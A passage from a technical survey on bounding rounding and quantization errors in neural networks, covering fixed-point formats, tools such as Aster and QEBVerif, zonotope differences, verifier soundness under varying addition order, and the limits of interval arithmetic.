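Netay also trained a digit classifier with xtorch. In two of the 11 consecutive training batches sampled, the loss, which measures how wrong the predictions are, had no exact digits left. Yet the network correctly classified 56 of the 60 images in one of these batches and 51 of 60 in the other. Netay argues that users should not receive results without exact digits, even when the label is right. Lauter and Volkova's criterion is more lenient, since it accepts any error too small to change the class.

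*Automated Numerical Stability Analysis of Deep Learning Operators* (Chen, 2026) brings the random rounding method to PyTorch and similar libraries, on both CPUs and GPUs. Its program, noisefloat, estimates the number of reliable digits after each operation, usually from three samples, and helps developers find the step that loses accuracy. For matrix multiplications, it does not randomize each internal rounding and may slightly change the inputs instead. Because the estimate is statistical, it can miss rare large errors.

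For large models, researchers have mostly given up on carrying a bound through the whole network. Yao and colleagues consider this impractical for deep models and bound the error of each operation separately. *LAMP* similarly controls the rounding error at each step of a language model when choosing the precision.

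## Fixed-point and quantized networks

Small controllers in cars, drones and aircraft often lack floating-point hardware, so engineers convert their networks to fixed-point numbers, which need only integer arithmetic. A fixed-point number with I integer bits, f fractional bits and a sign bit has a word length of I + f + 1 and can represent values up to about 2^I in magnitude.

### Why absolute bounds fit

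Every fixed-point rounding error has the same maximum size, so the analysis needs only an absolute bound. With f fractional bits, the maximum is 2^−f if the hardware drops the extra bits (truncation) and half of that if it rounds to the nearest representable number.

Fixed-point addition is exact, so fixed-point numbers suit the two-input network from the earlier sections, which only adds and subtracts. All its values are below 2, so if its inputs are multiples of 1/256, a 10-bit format with a sign bit, one integer bit and eight fractional bits computes y exactly. In the 16-bit bfloat16 format, the error could reach 0.0098.

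Errors come from multiplication. The product of two numbers with eight fractional bits has sixteen, and the hardware has to drop eight of them. For a dense layer whose weights and biases fit the format exactly, truncating each of the n products gives the error bound

ε′ = |W|ε + n·2^−f

for every unit. The floating-point recursion has the same first term, but its second term grows with the size of the layer's inputs. Here it doesn't. If the hardware keeps all the bits of the products and truncates only the finished sum, the second term shrinks to 2^−f. In the first layer of the digit network, that makes it 784 times smaller.

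The analysis still needs ranges to rule out overflow. The inputs of the pendulum network lie between −6 and 6, so they need three integer bits and a sign bit, which leaves 20 bits of a 24-bit word for the fraction. Each additional integer bit takes one from the fraction and doubles the rounding error. A loose range only loosens the error bound in floating-point arithmetic, but in fixed-point arithmetic it can also make the network itself less accurate, because the designer reserves bits for values that never occur.

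### Lauter and Volkova's fixed-point results

In backup slides to their 2021 talk, Lauter and Volkova apply their tool to fixed-point numbers. The user sets a word length, and the tool uses interval arithmetic to determine the number of integer bits for each variable. It then computes the shifts needed to align the binary points, bounds the error of each shift, and adds up the errors as it does for absolute floating-point bounds.

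| Network | Error bound, 24-bit words | Error bound, 32-bit words | Analysis time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.060 | 0.00073 | 20 seconds per class |
| Pendulum | 0.0000045 | 0.000000018 | 2 seconds |
| MobileNet | none | none | too long to finish |

The pendulum bound is plausible. With 20 fractional bits, one truncation introduces an error of at most about 0.00000095, so the bound equals the maximum error from about five truncations at the output.

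For Digits, 24 bits are enough if the winning class has a probability of at least 0.60, since the error bound of 0.060 is below the absolute margin of 0.1. But this bound is more than 400,000 times the floating-point bound of 1.1u at k = 24. Some of this gap is expected, because pixel values up to 255 take eight integer bits and sums of 784 products can take more. Lauter and Volkova don't list the integer bits for each layer, so it isn't clear how much of the gap this explains.

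Eight more bits should make the error about 256 times smaller. The factor is 250 for Pendulum but only 82 for Digits. With a floating-point bound such as 1.1u, the user can work out the precision from a single run. But Lauter and Volkova note that fixed-point analysis is hard to express in terms of one unit u, so the user has to repeat it for each word length.

The softmax argument in the same talk shows only that the final scores must be accurate to about 2^−6. The talk concludes from this that 6-bit fixed-point arithmetic is enough, but that conclusion leaves out the integer bits and the errors that build up in earlier layers.

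### Searching for the cheapest bit widths

A program can search for the smallest formats that meet a required error bound, instead of trying word lengths one by one. Benmaghnia, Martel and Seladji (2022), in *Fixed-Point Code Synthesis for Neural Networks*, do this by writing the requirements as linear inequalities between the numbers of bits. They tested seven networks with 33 to 200 neurons, and all seven met an error threshold of 2^−10 with 32-bit words, while six met 2^−4 with 16-bit words.

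However, the formats have no sound error bound, because the method takes the neurons' ranges from sample inputs and drops the product of two errors. Making the inequalities linear causes a bigger problem, because it replaces the exponent of a sum with the sum of the exponents. Two errors of 2^−9 add up to 2^−8, but this step would give 2^−18.

*Sound Mixed Fixed-Point Quantization of Neural Networks* (Lohar, Jeangoudoux and colleagues, 2023) presents Aster, a program that takes a trained network, its input ranges and a maximum error. Aster aims to quantize the network to mixed-precision fixed-point arithmetic while guaranteeing that the error stays within that maximum.

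It first uses interval arithmetic to find the number of integer bits needed. To save time, it replaces all the inputs of a layer with one range that covers them, and does the same for the weights and for the biases.

It then chooses the fractional bits. Suppose a network has two exact inputs, two hidden units and one output, and the output weights are 0.1 and 0.2. An error in the hidden units then reaches the output multiplied by at most 0.3. Each layer truncates once after the weighted sum and once after adding the bias. If a and b are the numbers of fractional bits at these two points in the first layer, and c and d in the second, a maximum error of 0.1 requires

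0.3 × (2^−a + 2^−b) + 2^−c + 2^−d ≤ 0.1.

(Lohar and colleagues, who give this example, use 0.35 instead of 0.3, which is the corresponding sum for the first layer's weights.)

Five fractional bits everywhere would satisfy the condition, with an error of 0.081. But Aster's cost function counts the bits for every weight, and the first layer has four weights while the second has two. Assuming 8-bit weights, the cost is

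32a + max(a, b) + b + 16c + max(c, d) + d.

Using five bits everywhere gives a total of 260. If each bit width must be between 4 and 8, the choice with the smallest total is a = 4, b = 5, c = 4 and d = 7, which gives a total of 216 and an error of 0.098. The extra bits go to the bias additions, where they increase the total least.

For a real network, Aster passes this problem to a mixed-integer linear programming solver, which optimizes a linear objective with some variables restricted to whole numbers. The term 2^−a is not linear in a, so Aster lists its possible values and assigns each a 0-or-1 variable, exactly one of which must be 1. Further constraints ensure that the values still fit in their integer bits after the rounding errors are added.

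The last step sets the formats inside each weighted sum. A sum of p products needs ⌈log₂ p⌉ + 1 extra fractional bits while the hardware adds it up, for example 10 for 500 products. Partial sums may overflow, because integer arithmetic wraps around and the final result is still correct if it fits. Aster also gives each weight enough bits to keep the products accurate, so the bound covers errors from converting the weights and from rounding during execution.

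Lohar and colleagues tested 18 controllers with 60 to 44,545 parameters. Aster found formats that guarantee an error of at most 0.001 for 15 of them, and at most 0.00001 for 14. The table compares Aster's running time for the 0.001 bound with that of Daisy, a general-purpose program that also gives sound bounds but repeats the error analysis for each combination of formats it tries.

| Controller | Parameters | Aster | Daisy, mixed formats |
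|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 60 | 1.7 seconds | 4.2 seconds |
| Cruise control, 3 hidden layers | 980 | 7.3 seconds | 4.9 minutes |
| Car steering (Unicycle) | 3,500 | 50 seconds | 2.8 hours |
| Oscillation control | 20,800 | 48 minutes | over 5 hours |
| Drone, largest version | 44,545 | 3.8 hours | over 5 hours |

When formats existed, the solver found them in at most 0.15 seconds, so other steps took nearly all of this time. For the Unicycle network, Aster assigned word lengths from 18 to 34 bits. The resulting circuit took 27 clock cycles, compared with 178 for Daisy's.

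Whether Aster's formats use the fewest bits depends on how one counts them. When Lohar and colleagues counted the bits of every variable separately, Daisy's mixed formats used fewer bits for eight of the nine controllers that both programs could handle at 0.001. Aster uses the same format throughout a layer, which keeps the search small and lets the generated code use loops.

Aster found no suitable formats for three controllers at either error limit because the interval ranges inside the networks grew to around a billion. Suitable formats may still exist. For one of the three, an aircraft collision-avoidance network, narrowing one input range from [−133, −129] to [−130, −129] let Aster find formats with an error below 0.001 in 16 seconds.

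The published formulas also fail to multiply the rounding error of the inputs by the weights when they carry it into the first layer. This understates the error if the absolute values of a unit's weights add up to more than 1. The omission makes no difference when the inputs are exact, which Aster lets the user specify.

### Comparing two networks

Engineers often want far shorter words than Aster's, such as 8 or 4 bits. Converting the weights to so few bits can change the output noticeably, so the user needs a bound on the total difference between the original and quantized networks.

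Bounding the outputs of the original and quantized networks separately, then subtracting the intervals, usually gives a poor bound on their difference. For example, suppose a network multiplies its input x by 0.73, and its quantized version multiplies x by 0.75. For x between 0 and 10, the outputs lie in [0, 7.3] and [0, 7.5]. Subtracting the first interval from the second gives [−7.3, 7.5]. The true difference is 0.02x, which lies in [0, 0.2].

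This is the dependency problem again, because the subtraction allows one network to receive x = 0 while the other receives x = 10. A better method computes the difference between the networks at every unit and carries it from layer to layer.

Let h be a unit's value in the original network, ĥ the corresponding value in the quantized network, and δ = ĥ − h. If the weight changes from w to ŵ, then

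ŵĥ − wh = ŵδ + (ŵ − w)h.

The first term passes on the existing difference, and the second adds the effect of changing the weight. In the example, both networks receive the same x, so δ = 0 and only 0.02x remains.

### QEBVerif

*QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022) builds a verification program on this formula. The idea comes from ReluDiff, an earlier program that compares two networks but cannot handle quantized activations. In the networks studied, each hidden unit of the quantized version rounds its weighted sum to a whole number of steps. It then clamps the result between zero, which has the same effect as ReLU, and the largest number the format can hold.

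Their example has two inputs, two hidden units and one output:

| | Original weights | Quantized weights |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden unit | 1.2, −0.2 | 1.25, −0.25 |
| Second hidden unit | −0.7, 0.8 | −0.75, 0.75 |
| Output | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.25, 0.75 |

The original inputs lie in [0.4, 0.8] and [0.2, 0.6]. The two networks scale their inputs slightly differently, so the scaled inputs differ from the start, by amounts in [−0.05, −0.025] and [−0.0375, −0.0125].

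Applying the formula to both inputs of the first hidden unit gives a difference in [−0.069, 0.008]. The quantized values are multiples of 0.25, so rounding can shift the difference by up to 0.125 in either direction, which widens the interval to [−0.194, 0.133]. For the second unit, the result is [−0.204, 0.123].

The program then handles the activation functions. After ReLU, the second unit's original value is at most 0.2 and its quantized value is at least zero, so the difference (quantized minus original) is at least −0.2. This raises the lower bound slightly. The program has to distinguish 18 cases at this step, because the original unit can be on, off or unstable and the quantized unit has six possible patterns.

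Applying the formula once more gives [−0.245, 0.118] for the output difference. Subtracting separate interval bounds for the two networks would give [−0.354, 0.330], which is almost twice as wide. The quantized inputs can take only 49 combinations, and the largest difference found by running both networks on all of them is 0.152.

Adding a fixed rounding interval at every unit still discards information about how the differences depend on the inputs. QEBVerif therefore has a symbolic version, which bounds each unit of both networks above and below by linear functions of the inputs. It subtracts these functions before substituting the input ranges, so that common terms cancel.

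If the resulting interval is too wide to prove the bound the user wants, QEBVerif encodes both networks as one mixed-integer program and uses an exact solver to search for an input where their outputs differ by at least that bound. If no such input exists, the bound holds.

Zhang and colleagues tested digit classifiers on 30 images, letting each pixel change by up to 3 on a 0-to-255 scale. The table shows the average width of the difference interval on the predicted class's score for the 8-bit versions.

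| Hidden layers | Parameters | Separate bounds, subtracted | Differences, intervals | Differences, symbolic | Time, symbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 100 units | 79,500 | 7.95 | 0.89 | 1.02 | 1.4 seconds |
| 3 × 100 units | 99,700 | 55.4 | 40.8 | 3.48 | 4.6 seconds |
| 2 × 512 units | 669,700 | 32.4 | 8.99 | 2.39 | 21 seconds |

Interval differences work well for one hidden layer but lose most of their advantage with three layers. The symbolic version's bounds stay much tighter, and its running time is still manageable, at about 4.6 minutes for a network with four hidden layers and nearly four million parameters.

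With very few bits, the symbolic version can make the bounds much wider. On an aircraft collision-avoidance network with narrow input ranges, it reduced the average width from 3.57 to 0.01 at 8 bits but increased it from 0.70 to 145.7 at 4 bits. The rounding terms are large at 4 bits, and each layer magnifies them. Subtracting separate bounds avoids this growth because clamping keeps every hidden value of the quantized network below 4.

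The exact solver helps when the intervals are too wide. In a larger test on the collision-avoidance network and four of the digit classifiers, the symbolic analysis alone proved 60% of the requested bounds. With up to an hour of solver time per task, QEBVerif settled 86%, and 89% when the solver also received the difference intervals of the hidden units. The solver is Gurobi. Lohar and colleagues rejected it for Aster because its numerical tolerance, about 0.000001, is too coarse for tiny rounding errors. QEBVerif's tests used required bounds of 0.05 and more, so the tolerance matters only when the actual error is very close to the required bound.

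For classifiers, QEBVerif bounds only the score of the class that the original network predicts. That bound alone doesn't prove that the quantized network predicts the same class, because quantization may raise another class's score.

### Subtracting two zonotopes

In 2026, Debbas and colleagues published a different method, which carries one zonotope through the original network and another through the quantized one, and subtracts the two at the end. They compared it with QEBVerif's older symbolic analysis on collision-avoidance networks, in tests described in the section on affine arithmetic.

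The original network needs only the usual ReLU rule. For the quantized network, Debbas and colleagues derive a rule that covers rounding and clamping in one step. Like the ReLU rule, it replaces the function with a line and a new noise symbol. They prove that no other line gives a smaller error term for the combined step. For a weighted sum between −2 and 4, measured in steps of the format, the rule gives a line with slope 0.73 and an error term of 0.91. Treating rounding and then clamping separately would add two noise symbols, with error terms of 0.33 and 0.67 that total 1.0.

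The final subtraction is less precise because the two zonotopes have separate noise symbols, even for the inputs. In the example with the weights 0.73 and 0.75, the input is 5 + 5ε₁ in one network and 5 + 5ε₂ in the other. The difference is 0.1 + 3.75ε₂ − 3.65ε₁, which again gives [−7.3, 7.5]. With a shared symbol, the difference would be 0.1 + 0.1ε₁, or [0, 0.2].

Debbas and colleagues also tested shared input symbols and found almost no difference. The average width over all 150 experiments was 361.2 with shared symbols and 361.1 without. Experiments with wide input ranges dominate this average. In those experiments, most of the width probably comes from the noise symbols that the activation functions add, and these stay separate in both versions.

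A bound on quantization error should shrink as the number of bits increases. When each input could change by up to 19 steps of 1/256, the zonotope bounds changed by less than 0.3% between 6 and 10 bits, so almost none of their width reflected the quantization. QEBVerif's symbolic bounds did tighten with more bits.

For narrower inputs, the zonotopes did better. The table gives the average width over all outputs when each input could move by 6 steps.

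| Bits | Constrained zonotopes | QEBVerif, symbolic |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5.1 | 34.3 |
| 8 | 5.1 | 7.6 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 2.8 |

At this input width, constrained zonotopes took 0.17 seconds on average and the symbolic analysis took 0.49 seconds. When the inputs could move by 13 steps, the symbolic bounds were already tighter, with an average width of 74 against 112 for constrained zonotopes. These widths cannot be compared with those Zhang and colleagues report, because Debbas and colleagues average over all outputs and use only one input point, though with ten networks.

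Debbas and colleagues suggest choosing the method according to the input range. Since each method gives a valid interval for the same difference, a user can also run several and keep the overlap of the intervals.

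## What a bound guarantees, and under which assumptions

An error bound B comes with a set of inputs and a set of permitted executions. The full guarantee is that

|computed output − exact output| ≤ B

for every input in the set and every permitted execution. For a relative bound, the right-hand side is B times the size of the exact output.

The guarantee applies to the stored weights and the input value the network receives. It does not cover earlier rounding, such as the rounding of a grey level entered as 100/255, which has no finite binary form.

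A rounding bound does not show that the exact network is correct. One network that Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined calculates the day of the week. The language model that wrote it set one constant to 4 instead of 5, so every answer was off by one day. The network's rounding error was still zero, because float32 computes its sums exactly.

The guarantee also holds only for inputs in the specified set, and users usually get no warning when an input falls outside it. Another network in the same collection computes shortest-path distances exactly up to 4,096 but returns 4,096 for anything longer. On a path whose edges all have length 5, the first wrong answer occurs at the 820th edge. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest treating an output of 4,096 as an error message.

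### Overflow and very small numbers

Overflow, which breaks the standard model of rounding, can depend on the order of addition. In float16, whose largest finite number is 65,504, evaluating 40,000 + 40,000 − 48,000 from left to right gives infinity. Subtracting 48,000 from the first number before adding the second gives the correct 32,000.

Murray rules out overflow for every summation order at once by adding up the absolute values of the products. Apart from a tiny allowance for underflow, overflow is ruled out if this sum, multiplied by 1 + γₙ and then increased by the absolute value of the bias, stays below the largest number in the format. In the example, the absolute values add up to 128,000, so the check fails even though one order is safe.

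The overflow check needs a limit on the layer's computed inputs, which earlier rounding may have made larger than the exact ones. The error bound for the earlier layers gives this limit, but it is valid only if those layers did not overflow. Murray therefore alternates the two calculations, checking layer 1 for overflow, bounding its error, using that bound to check layer 2, and so on.

Very small numbers need a separate error bound. Below the smallest normal number, IEEE-754 uses evenly spaced subnormal numbers, which have fewer significant bits the closer they are to zero. In float32, a product in this range has an absolute error of at most 2^−150, and sums are exact. To save time, some software replaces all subnormal results with zero (flush-to-zero). The error can then reach 2^−126, about 17 million times as much, and can affect additions too. TensorFlow flushed to zero in both float32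 and float64 when Murray tested individual multiplications and additions, and it had no supported way to turn this off.

This hardly matters for an absolute bound, because Murray's extra term is only about 2 × 10^−35 for a sum of 784 products in float32. It matters more for a relative bound. If a class's score is 100 below the highest, softmax computes e^−100, or about 4 × 10^−44. Flushing this to zero gives a relative error of 100%, and even rounding it to a subnormal number can give one of about 2%. A relative bound that covers every class therefore requires a proof that no exponential gets this small.

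### The order of operations

An analysis program that follows the network's additions one by one may give a guarantee that holds only for the order it uses. Suppose a unit adds 1 and forty copies of 2^−9 in bfloat16. If the program adds the small numbers first, every step is exact, and interval arithmetic returns the single value 1.078125. If a machine starts from 1 instead, each addition of 2^−9 rounds back to 1, so its result is 1, which lies outside the interval. The formula with γₙ allows an error of 0.21, which is loose but covers both results.

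Many processors can also combine a multiplication and an addition into one step with a single rounding. In bfloat16, multiplying 1.0078125 by itself and then subtracting 1.015625 gives 0 with separate steps and about 0.00006 with a fused step. The γₙ formula covers both results, because a fused step only removes a rounding. Intervals with outward rounding also cover both, giving [0, 0.0078125]. But an analysis that copies the network's own rounding to nearest, as Hwang and colleagues do, returns only 0 and misses the fused result.

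The order of summation makes no difference in some networks, such as the Luhn network, whose sums are whole numbers within 2^24 and therefore exact in float32. Bhattacharjee and colleagues apply the same limit to fractions by counting in units of a suitable power of two, as long as the numbers stay within the format's exponent range. Fused steps make no difference either, but the number format does. One of their networks, which measures distances in a maze, is exact for up to 1.39 million steps in float32 but goes wrong from step 684 in float16.

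Neither this result nor the γₙ bound for float32 holds on reduced-precision matrix units. TF32 keeps only 11 significant bits of each factor, so it cannot represent 2,049 exactly. Rounding a factor to TF32 can introduce a relative error about 8,000 times the unit roundoff used in a float32 analysis.

Fast convolution methods invalidate the bounds for a different reason. Winograd and Fourier methods reduce the number of multiplications by combining inputs with each other, and weights with each other, before multiplying. This creates unwanted terms that cancel later, but their rounding errors remain. Because these methods don't compute the sum of products that the γₙ formula describes, they need a separate error analysis.

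### Rounding in the analysis program

The network and the program analyzing it can both make rounding errors, and an analysis has to account for each source separately. Tobler and colleagues built a robustness certifier that avoids rounding errors by computing with exact fractions, but its proofs assume that the network also runs in exact arithmetic. Murray reports that Jin and colleagues found that rounding inside other certifiers had made the certified distances too large, and that some inputs within those distances were misclassified.

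For a classifier of small colour photographs, bounding how much each layer can lengthen a vector took tens of hours with exact fractions. The certifier needs these bounds once per network. Murray does the heaviest part of the calculation in float64, bounds the rounding error and adds that bound to the result. This took 19.5 seconds and gave the same bounds to about ten digits.

Using a more precise format for the analysis than for the network can make the result wrong. Outward rounding in float64 widens an interval by about one part in 10^16, too little to cover the much larger rounding errors of a float32 network. Miné (2004), in *Relational Abstract Domains for the Detection of Floating-Point Run-Time Errors*, therefore warns against using a more precise format with plain intervals. An analysis that adds explicit terms for the network's rounding errors can use any convenient format for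 its own calculations.

### Affine forms with interval coefficients

Miné developed such terms while working on a program that checks flight software for errors such as overflow. Methods that track relations between variables have to rearrange formulas, for instance by simplifying (a + b) − b to a, but floating-point arithmetic does not obey such rules. Miné therefore describes each floating-point operation as an exact operation with uncertain coefficients, which the program can rearrange freely. *The pitfalls of verifying floating-point computations* describes this as replacing a deterministic calculation in floating-point numbers with a nondeterministic one in real numbers.

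To add two forms, the program first computes their exact sum. It then widens the sum by u times the size of every coefficient in both forms, and by the smallest positive number in the format to cover underflow. The factor is u instead of u/2 so that the bound holds for every IEEE rounding direction.

Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018), in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, use this method in DeepZ, a verifier based on zonotopes. Each coefficient of an affine form becomes an interval:

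x = [a₀, b₀] + [a₁, b₁]ε₁ + … + [aₘ, bₘ]εₘ.

For the original two-input network in bfloat16, where u = 1/128, Miné's rule gives

- h₁ = [1.4882, 1.5118] + [0.0992, 0.1008]ε₁ + [0.0992, 0.1008]ε₂
- h₂ = [0.4882, 0.5118] + [0.0992, 0.1008]ε₁ − [0.0992, 0.1008]ε₂
- y = [0.9607, 1.0393] + [−0.0032, 0.0032]ε₁ + [0.1968, 0.2032]ε₂.

The symbol for x₁ still cancels almost completely, and y lies in [0.754, 1.246]. The exact range is [0.8, 1.2], so the allowance for rounding is about 0.046 on each side. That is less than the 0.0693 from the error recursion but far more than the 0.0098 from a separate symbol for each rounding. The intervals do not record which rounding caused which error, so the errors cannot cancel.

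For an unstable ReLU, DeepZ also rounds the slope of the line both down and up and uses the interval between the two values.

DeepPoly, described by Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, gives each unit a lower and an upper linear bound in terms of earlier units. To find a unit's range, it substitutes these bounds backwards until only the inputs remain. Singh and colleagues note that the method is unsound in floating-point arithmetic unless it accounts for rounding, so they again use Miné's interval coefficients. For tanh on a very narrow range, rounding can make the bounding line cross the curve. DeepPoly detects this and returns a plain interval.

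Both programs are part of ERAN, a collection of verifiers from ETH Zurich's SRI Lab. Its developers describe it as sound under floating-point arithmetic, except for the external optimization solver that two of its other analyses use.

GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly for graphics processors, widens every product by one unit in the last place to cover rounding in the network's multiplications. It adds nothing extra for the network's additions, because the analysis performs the same additions with outward rounding. This argument works when the network adds in the same order as the analysis. The GPUPoly paper claims that the result holds for any order, and Murray accepts this without checking it.

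### The deployed network

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity dispute such claims in *No Soundness in the Real World*. They call a verifier theoretically sound if it bounds the network's exact output despite its own rounding, and practically sound if it bounds every output the deployed network can return. Because the order of addition can vary, they define the deployed network's output as the set of all results with nonzero probability.

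An interval computed by adding the terms in one order provably contains the exact sum, and also the computed sum if the machine uses the same order and format. If the machine may use any order, however, there are always sums for which the interval misses a possible result, and the same is true of zonotopes with Miné's rounding terms. In the example with forty small numbers, these terms reduce the lower bound from 1.078 to about 1.056, which still excludes the machine's answer of 1.

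An interval analysis would be safe if it followed the orders of addition that give the lowest and highest results, but these are hard to find. Szász and colleagues show that simple rules, such as adding the largest numbers first, do not always find them. Trying every order is impractical, since there are more than 34 million ways to add just ten numbers. They suspect that the problem is NP-hard, in which case the time needed would probably grow exponentially with the length of the sum. Other researchers have proved that the similar problem of finding the order with the smallest worst-case error is NP-hard.

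Szász and colleagues conclude that a practically sound verifier must either make strong assumptions about the execution environment or use a prohibitive amount of computation. If the environment always performs the same operations in the same order, interval analysis can follow them, but it must match every detail of the execution. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic as a promising alternative.

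### A cheap check under standard rules

The γₙ formula avoids the search for the worst order but gives a looser bound. Murray uses it to build a fast robustness check that accounts for rounding.

Most checks of this type rely on a Lipschitz constant L, the most that the exact margin can change per unit of change in the input. The computed margin has no such constant, because rounding can move an output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray therefore applies L only to the exact network and pays for rounding twice, once at the original input and once at the changed one. If an input may move by up to r, the label is safe when

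computed margin − L·r − E₁ − E₂ > 0

for every competing class. E₁ bounds the rounding error of the margin at the original input, and E₂ bounds it at every input within distance r. Suppose the computed margin is 0.50, L is 1.2, r is 0.3, E₁ is 0.01 and E₂ is 0.02. The left-hand side is 0.50 − 0.36 − 0.03 = 0.11, so the label is safe.

On a laptop, this check took between two and eight milliseconds per input, after at most about three minutes of preparation per network. A guarantee for a floating-point network can therefore take little computing time. This does not contradict Szász and colleagues, because the check makes strong assumptions. Every operation must follow the standard rounding rules in a known format, and the activation functions must not round. The proof does not cover fused layers, special hardware routines or reduced-precision matrix units. Murray ran the networks one operation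 at a time on an ordinary processor instead of using TensorFlow.

### Testing certificates that ignore rounding

Murray also tested whether certificates that assume exact arithmetic fail in practice. L usually overstates how fast the margin changes, which gives these certificates some slack that might have been enough to cover the rounding error.

It was not always enough. Murray ran the certifier from Tobler and colleagues on three normally trained image classifiers. For each classifier, he started from a test image, crossed into another class and moved back towards the boundary. He was searching for two nearly identical inputs with different computed labels, where the certifier declared one input safe at a distance that included the other. He stopped after finding 30 such pairs per classifier and repeated the search in other formats.

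| Format | Distance between the two inputs |
|---|---|
| float16 | 4 × 10^−4 to 9 × 10^−3 |
| float32 | 4 × 10^−8 to 2 × 10^−6 |
| float64 | 10^−16 to 5 × 10^−15 |

The distances users care about are much larger. The standard values for the three classifiers are 0.3, 0.25 and 0.141, and the smallest of these is about 70,000 times the largest distance in the float32 row. The gap is much smaller in float16, where a distance of 0.009 is slightly more than the distance produced by changing one pixel by two of its 256 grey levels.

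Ignoring rounding seems to do little harm in ordinary float32 networks at normal distances, where Murray's other search found no failures. Murray points out that this is only because the rounding errors happen to be tiny, and the certifier never checks that they are. Specially altered weights can cause such failures at normal distances, and none of the eight verifiers that Szász and colleagues tested reliably detected networks with such weights.

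### Machine-checked proofs and real hardware

Murray proved the main results behind the bound in Rocq, a language for machine-checked proofs, assuming ten standard properties of matrix norms. The Rocq proof fixes one order of addition, and the extension to any order comes from textbook theory. Murray's extension to flush-to-zero has only a written proof. The certifier is about 2,000 lines of Python without a formal proof, so a programming mistake could still produce a wrong certificate. On Tobler and colleagues' three image classifiers, its exact-arithmetic part reproduced the results of their formally verified program.

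The verifier and the user's machine may also run different networks. Engineers often export a network from one program to another before verifying it, and the two programs may treat image borders or missing words differently. A correct proof would then apply to the wrong network. *TorchLean* is meant to prevent this with a shared network definition. It can also import bounds from outside programs, and Lean checks those bounds against the shared definition before accepting them.

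*TorchLean* can run networks on Nvidia graphics processors, but it treats the routines there as external code and does not prove how they behave. For example, it can prove that a fast method for attention computes the same mathematical function as the ordinary one, but that proof does not establish how the processor's code rounds.

Users can test whether a machine follows the assumed rules, as Murray did with TensorFlow. For float16, they could test every pair of numbers, since there are only about 4.3 billion pairs. Float32 has about 18 billion billion, so a test can cover only a tiny fraction. Testing single operations also doesn't show how a library's matrix routines combine those operations.

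## Why the bounds become loose

A sound bound can be twice the real error or a billion times the real error. There are four main causes:

- **Forgotten correlations.** The analysis lets two quantities vary independently although they depend on the same inputs or the same earlier rounding. This is the dependency problem.
- **Unstable ReLUs.** When a ReLU may be on or off, the analysis has to replace it with an approximation that covers both cases.
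- **Aligned roundings.** A worst-case bound allows for every rounding error to have its maximum size and push the result in the same direction.
- **Depth.** Each layer multiplies the bound it receives by its own worst case, although no single input or error produces the worst case in every layer.

### Ten layers of random weights

Suppose a network has ten linear layers of 100 units each, with random weights drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. Every input has an error of at most 1, in some small unit, and the layers add no rounding errors.

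Each unit adds up 100 errors, each multiplied by a weight of about 0.1. If the signs are random, most of the errors cancel, and the sum is typically about √100 × 0.1 = 1 times the size of one incoming error. Errors therefore typically stay about the same size from layer to layer.

Interval arithmetic multiplies the radius by the sum of the absolute weights. The average absolute weight is 0.08, so the radius grows by a factor of 100 × 0.08 = 8 per layer. After ten layers, it has grown by a factor of 8^10, or about one billion.

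The largest error that can occur is far smaller. Multiplying the ten weight matrices together gives a single matrix whose entries are again about 0.1 in size. The absolute values in one of its rows add up to about 8, so input errors can't shift an output by much more than 8. An output shifts that far only if the signs of the input errors match the signs in its row. Interval arithmetic computes its bound as if the signs matched perfectly in every unit of every layer. Affine arithmetic gives the correct bound of about 8 because it handles linear layers exactly.

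The growth depends on weights with mixed signs. If all the weights are positive, taking their absolute values changes nothing, and interval arithmetic is exact for linear layers.

With mixed signs, the interval bound can grow even when the network shrinks every error. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* gives an example of a recurrent network that, at every step, rotates a pair of values by 45 degrees, shortens it by 15% and adds a new input of size at most ε. The pair never gets longer than about 4.7ε. But interval arithmetic encloses each rotated square in a larger upright square, so the bound grows about 1.2-fold per step and reaches roughly 23,000ε after 50 steps. A disc keeps its shape when it rotates, so tracking its radius instead gives a bound of 4.7ε at every step.

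### Two copies of one ReLU

Unstable ReLUs can loosen a bound even when the analysis tracks correlations. Suppose two hidden units both compute ReLU(x) and the output is their difference, which is always zero.

When a network subtracts one ReLU unit from another and both take the same input x, the true output is always zero. If x lies between 1 and 3, both units output x, so affine arithmetic gives exactly zero, while interval arithmetic gives [−2, 2]. If x lies between −1 and 1, affine arithmetic approximates each unit as 0.5x + 0.25 plus an error term of magnitude up to 0.25 with its own noise symbol. The x terms cancel in the subtraction, but the two error terms don't, so the output range is [−0.5, 0.5]. Interval arithmetic gives [−1, 1] in this case.

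### A limit of interval arithmetic

Training can make interval bounds tighter, but Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) proved in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* that for some very simple tasks, assuming exact arithmetic, no network can avoid the looseness altogether.

One example has three inputs, −2, 0 and 2. The network's output must be negative at −2 and 2 and positive at 0. Interval arithmetic must also prove that the sign stays the same within distance r of each point, for every r below 1 (half the gap between neighbouring points). No ReLU network of any size or shape can meet both requirements.

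The function 1 − |x| shows the difficulty. It has the right sign everywhere, and a network can compute it as

1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

For x between −r and r, each ReLU lies between 0 and r, so interval arithmetic gives [1 − 2r, 1]. This interval is enough to prove that the output is positive when r is below 0.5, but not when r is 0.5 or more. The true range is [1 − r, 1]. The output could reach 1 − 2r only if both ReLUs equaled r at once, which is impossible for any x.

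The general proof uses the continuity of a ReLU network's output: because the output has to change sign at −1 and at 1, it is zero at both. Mirman and colleagues prove that whenever a ReLU network has the same output at two inputs, some interval strictly between them has a computed range that includes that output. The computed range for some interval strictly between −1 and 1 therefore includes zero, so interval arithmetic cannot prove the output's sign on that interval.

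The condition "for every r below 1" is essential, because a suitable network exists for any fixed radius below 1, such as 0.99. This follows from earlier work showing that, for any continuous function, some network has interval bounds as close to the function's true ranges as desired.

Networks with one hidden layer face a stronger limit. Mirman and colleagues place points two units apart, give them alternating labels and require outputs of exactly 1 or −1 at the points. For a radius α of at most 1, interval arithmetic cannot prove all the labels once there are ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more points, whatever the weights, even though some one-hidden-layer networks classify every point correctly. This threshold is 9 points for α = 0.5 and 25 for α = 0.1.

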